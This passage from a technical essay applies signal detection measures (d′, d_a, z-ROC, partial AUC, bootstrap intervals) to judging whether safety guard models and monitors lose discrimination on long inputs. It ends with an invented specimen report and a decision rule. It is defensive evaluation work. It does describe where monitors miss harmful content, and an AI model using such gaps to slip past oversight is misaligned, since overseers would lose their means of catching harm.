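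Another method is to ask the same question many times at a non-zero temperature and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Twenty samples allow at most 21 different scores and poorly separate transcripts that rarely get a "yes". A transcript with a 0.1% chance of a "yes" on each sample gets no "yes" answers in 98% of such tests, and one with a 1% chance gets none in 82%. Reading an 800,000-token transcript twenty times also means processing 16 million tokens, unless the provider can reuse the first reading.

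An evaluator can vary the strictness of the prompt and get a pair of hit and false-alarm rates from each version, but a prompt can change discrimination as well as the threshold. Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain, from 60% to 99%. When QwQ-32B reasoned first, a 90% requirement raised its hit rate on one data set from 21.5% to 40.1%. False alarms were limited to 1% in both cases, so a shifted threshold cannot explain the gain. When the models did not reason first, such prompts changed the hit rate less or not at all. Evaluators who use this method should run the same prompts in every condition and compare the results prompt by prompt, because points from different prompts may not belong to one ROC curve.

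A forced choice removes willingness to flag altogether. The monitor reads a harmful and a harmless transcript and has to pick the harmful one. If it compares the scores it would have given them separately, and has no preference for either position, its expected share of correct choices equals the AUC. For normal scores with equal spread,

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

so 85% correct gives a d′ of about 1.47. Monitors may prefer whichever transcript comes first, so each pair should appear in both orders. The method also doubles the length of the input, which is awkward in a test of length and impossible if two transcripts exceed the model's limit. Reading them side by side may also make the harmful action stand out in a way it would not in daily use.

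Forced choices can be too easy as well. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Jon-Paul Cacioli asked three models to pick the correct answer to factual questions from four options. Two were right 97.5% and 94.5% of the time, which left little room to measure differences between subjects. Cacioli recommends making the wrong options harder to rule out until accuracy is between 70% and 85%. If scores are available, it is simpler to score the twins separately and measure how often the harmful one scores higher. This rate can exceed the AUC because it ignores differences between pairs, which affect how well a single threshold works.

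### When harmful and harmless scores differ in spread

d′ is based on the assumption that harmful and harmless scores have equal spread. An evaluator can test this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for several thresholds. The resulting plot, called a z-ROC, is a straight line if both sets of scores are normally distributed. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful ones, so a slope of 1 means equal spread.

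When the slope is not 1, d′ changes with the threshold. A better measure is d_a, the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. At any point on the line,

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

and d_a equals d′ when s is 1. The next table moves only the threshold in two hypothetical classifiers. In both, harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.67 in classifier A, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 in classifier B.

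| Classifier | z-ROC slope | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.00 | 88% | 16% | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| A | 0.6 | 2.33 | 66% | 1% | 2.73 | 2.18 |
| B | 1.67 | 1.00 | 95% | 16% | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| B | 1.67 | 2.33 | 29% | 1% | 1.78 | 2.43 |

Neither classifier has gained or lost any discrimination, but someone who computes d′ from a single threshold would conclude that A has improved and that B has lost a third of its discrimination. Collecting more data does not help. Rotello, Masson and Verde studied a similar error with percentage correct in 2008 and showed that larger samples make the false conclusion more likely, because the estimate becomes more precise without becoming less biased.

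Cacioli's study gives reason to expect unequal spread in language models' scores. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Each answer's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, and correct answers stood in for harmful items. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, data set and temperature, so scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, compared with a typical value of about 0.80 in human recognition memory.

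The study's d_a values may be unreliable. The printed formula multiplies z(H), rather than z(F), by s, which would be right only if s were the inverse ratio. If scores are normal, AUC should equal Φ(d_a/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Mistral's published d_a of 1.97 at a temperature of 1 would then imply an AUC of 0.92, but the measured AUC was 0.71. Cacioli reports that Mistral's d_a depended heavily on how the scores were binned, while AUC did not. AUC and hits at a matched false-alarm rate are therefore safer than any fitted measure when an evaluator has the individual scores.

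Cacioli also tested whether temperature shifts a model's criterion the way a change in rewards shifts a person's. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion became stricter, as predicted, but AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. Temperature had also changed the answers themselves, and accuracy fell in every condition, from 59.2% to 33.6% in one model, so the higher AUC did not reflect greater knowledge.

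Changing the temperature is no substitute for moving the threshold, even in a guard model that writes only one token. If a harmful input has a margin of +2 and a harmless one has a margin of −2, sampling at a temperature of 1 flags the harmful input 88% of the time and the harmless one 12% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the rates are 73% and 27%. The d′ of the sampled verdicts falls from 2.4 to 1.2, although the margins haven't changed. An evaluator should keep the deployed temperature and move the threshold on the scores.

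### A guard model whose diagnosis depends on the slope

Unequal spread matters for the guard-model results discussed earlier. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes provide two thresholds at each input length, which is enough to estimate a rough slope. The values here are calculated from the rates Chen and colleagues published, assuming normally distributed scores.

Qwen3Guard-Gen's slope is about 1.3 at both 256 and 32,768 words, and its d_a falls from 2.2 to 1.5, so the conclusion that it lost discrimination still holds. Qwen3Guard-Stream's slope is about 2.1 at both lengths, and all four points lie close to a single line. Its d_a is 1.62 on short inputs and 1.59 on long ones, although the equal-spread formula gives a fall in d′ from 1.81 to 0.76 in strict mode. On this analysis, a higher effective threshold caused the whole drop in hits.

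A slope as high as 2.1 means that the very highest scores are weaker evidence of harm than slightly lower ones, because many harmless inputs mistakenly get very high scores. The long inputs show this pattern. Loose mode flagged harmful passages 2.8 times as often as harmless ones, and the ratio was 5.4 among the additional passages that only strict mode flagged.

But two thresholds per length are too few to check whether the z-ROC is straight, and the passages differed between lengths. The diagnosis for Qwen3Guard-Stream is therefore undetermined until someone compares the scores directly. LlamaGuard3-8B has only one threshold, and a higher threshold alone could explain its results only if the z-ROC slope were about 2.2. For PolyGuard-7B, the slope would have to be above 4. An evaluator who has only verdicts should repeat the calculation with slopes from about 0.5 to 2, and make no diagnosis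 if the answer changes within that range.

### What AUC and other single numbers leave out

AUC averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates, so false-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. A classifier could lose all its hits in that region and become useless to an operator who can accept only 1% false alarms, yet its AUC would barely change.

The hit rate can change greatly within this narrow region. *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies* reports that a probe developed at Anthropic caught 96.8% of positive cases at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 89.5% at 1%, but only 25.6% at 0.1%. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, a classifier that reasoned before answering caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses in one data set at its default threshold, where the false-alarm rate was 17.9%, but none when false alarms were limited to 1%.

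If the operator has already chosen a false-alarm rate, the hit rate at that rate is the most useful result. If the rate is undecided or will differ between customers, a better summary is partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm limit, say 5%. Dividing this area by the limit gives the average hit rate over the range. Partial AUC also changes less than a single hit rate when the scores of one or two harmless items change. When the ROC curves of two conditions cross, the report should give hit rates on both sides of the crossing.

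Other summary metrics also depend on both discrimination and the threshold. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains a proposal to replace F1 with the g-mean, the geometric mean of the hit rate and the share of harmless items that pass. Unlike F1, the g-mean does not depend on how common harmful items are. But in the worked example with short and long inputs, hits fall from 90% to 60%, and the g-mean drops from 0.92 to 0.77 if only the threshold has moved and to 0.75 if the harmless scores have not changed. The g-mean therefore separates these two causes no better than accuracy does.

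Ratios can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a stricter threshold look like better discrimination. Police have shown witnesses lineup photographs either all at once (simultaneous) or one at a time (sequential). In a 2011 meta-analysis of 72 tests with 13,143 participants, Steblay, Dysart and Wells divided correct identifications by false ones. The ratio was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. By 2013, about a third of US police precincts used the sequential method. But this ratio usually rises when people become less willing to choose anyone. In the guard-model example, raising the threshold alone would increase it from 18 to about 160. Later ROC analyses of several large experiments, with 5,411 participants in total, found no advantage for sequential lineups and some evidence that simultaneous ones are better. Some researchers dispute whether ROC analysis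 properly measures witnesses' discrimination, though a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences preferred it to the ratio in 2014.

Recent papers on safety classifiers vary in how much their metrics help a reader diagnose degradation. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports AUC and hit rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which is close to what a matched comparison needs. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers models' written reasoning as well as their answers, defines separate false-alarm and miss rates alongside F1. A reader can at least estimate d′ from those two rates, but not from F1 alone.

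TWGuard's developers report the false-positive rate because, in their deployment experience, false alarms annoy users and increase maintenance costs. They also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which needs no threshold but depends on the share of harmful items in the test. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that neither this area nor AUC shows how many false alarms staff will face when real cases are rare. An evaluator can add that number in a sentence, for example that at a false-positive rate of 1%, a service handling a million harmless messages a day will wrongly flag 10,000 of them. *If you're presenting a classifier that detects misalignment* notes that ROC curves and AUC remain the most common summaries despite their known shortcomings.

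### How uncertain the comparison is

A matched comparison has two sources of error, because the harmful items determine the hit rates and the harmless ones determine the thresholds. A bootstrap can account for both. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw harmful and harmless items at random, with replacement, until each group is as large as the original. Every time an item is drawn, include all its versions.
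2. Reset the threshold in each condition, using only the harmless items just drawn.
3. Compute the hit rates and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the versions of an item together in each resample makes the interval paired. It is easy to forget to reset the threshold in each resample, and this omission usually makes the interval too narrow. If many inputs come from the same document or agent session, the evaluator should resample whole documents or sessions instead of individual inputs.

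To account for the threshold's uncertainty, Shire and Kim instead split the harmless prompts at random 1,000 times into one part that set the threshold and another that tested it, and repeated this for five training runs of each probe. Splitting also prevents the evaluator from measuring false alarms on the same prompts that set the threshold.

The precision of a false-alarm estimate depends on how many harmless items lie above the threshold. With k such items, the relative uncertainty is roughly 1/√k, or about 50% for four items and 10% for 100. *BioFirewall* had 362 harmless records, so about four of them determined its 1% threshold, which it rightly describes as unstable. Getting 100 items above a 1% threshold takes 10,000 harmless inputs. An evaluator with only 1,000 could compare hits at 5%, where about 50 would lie above the threshold, and report the result at 1% as tentative.

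When there are no false alarms at all, the bootstrap fails, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. A simple bound works better. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so zero false alarms in 300 cases are compatible with any rate up to about 1%. The same rule gave the number of transcripts needed in the 1-in-26,000 example.

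Researchers sometimes fit a line to the measured part of an ROC curve, on normal or logistic scales, and extend it to false-alarm rates too low to measure. The extrapolated values can be far off. For the Anthropic probe, a line on normal scales through its results at false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% predicts a hit rate of 72% at 0.1%, nearly three times the measured 25.6%. A report should mark extrapolated values and never base a diagnosis on them alone.

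### A specimen report

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a guard model tested on 600 harmful and 3,000 harmless items, each at two lengths. The harmless items include 300 hard ones. The operator's program lets an input through if the guard model returns no usable output.

| Measure | 250 words | 32,000 words | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items without a usable output | 0 | 12 | +12 |
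| Harmless items without a usable output | 0 | 24 | +24 |
| Hits at the deployed threshold | 77.5% | 42.0% | −35.5 points (−40 to −31) |
| False alarms at the deployed threshold | 2.0% | 0.4% | −1.6 points (−2.1 to −1.1) |
| False alarms on hard harmless items | 9.0% | 2.3% | −6.7 points (−10 to −4) |
| Hits with the threshold reset to 2% false alarms | 77.5% | 60.8% | −16.7 points (−22 to −12) |
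| Average hits at 0–5% false alarms (partial AUC) | 77% | 61% | −16 points (−21 to −11) |
| AUC | 0.970 | 0.933 | −0.037 (−0.046 to −0.028) |

Resetting the threshold on long inputs raises the hit rate from 42.0% to 60.8%, a gain of 18.8 points (interval 14 to 23), and leaves a loss of 16.7 points. Judged by AUC alone, the decline would have looked minor.

### A decision rule with four outcomes

A diagnosis needs two intervals from such a report. One is for the loss that remains at the matched false-alarm rate, and the other is for the change in hits when the operator resets the threshold on long inputs. The evaluator also needs a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. With a margin of five points, the rule is:

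| Loss at the matched false-alarm rate | Change in hits from resetting the threshold | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Interval within ±5 points | Interval entirely beyond 5 points | Threshold shift |
| Interval entirely above 5 points | Interval within ±5 points | Lost discrimination |
| Interval entirely above 5 points | Interval entirely beyond 5 points, in either direction | Both |
| Either interval crosses a limit | Either interval crosses a limit | Undetermined |

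If both intervals lie within ±5 points, there is no change worth diagnosing. The change from resetting the threshold can be negative, for example when scores for harmless inputs have risen.

The rule requires the interval to lie inside the margin because a difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test is small. Cacioli set similar limits in advance, using simulations to decide how small a change in AUC would count as no change. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tests how emotional steering affects a model's assessments of damaged buildings, uses a simpler rule. It classifies a change as a criterion shift if d′ moves by at most 0.10 and c by more than 0.10. That tolerance is reasonable only for a very large test. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items in each of two separate samples, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the 95% interval for a difference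 in d′ is about ±0.75.

The outcome should also be "undetermined" if too few harmless items lie above the threshold, or if the diagnosis depends on how the evaluator counts outputs without a verdict. Dong and colleagues similarly report a model's criterion as estimable only if the model's discrimination is high enough and the standard error is small enough.

For the specimen, both intervals lie entirely beyond five points, so the diagnosis is "both". The 12 harmful items without an output do not change this, since they account for at most 2 of the 16.7 points. The operator should fix the output fault, set a separate threshold for long inputs and then look for a better way to score them, such as smaller chunks or further training.
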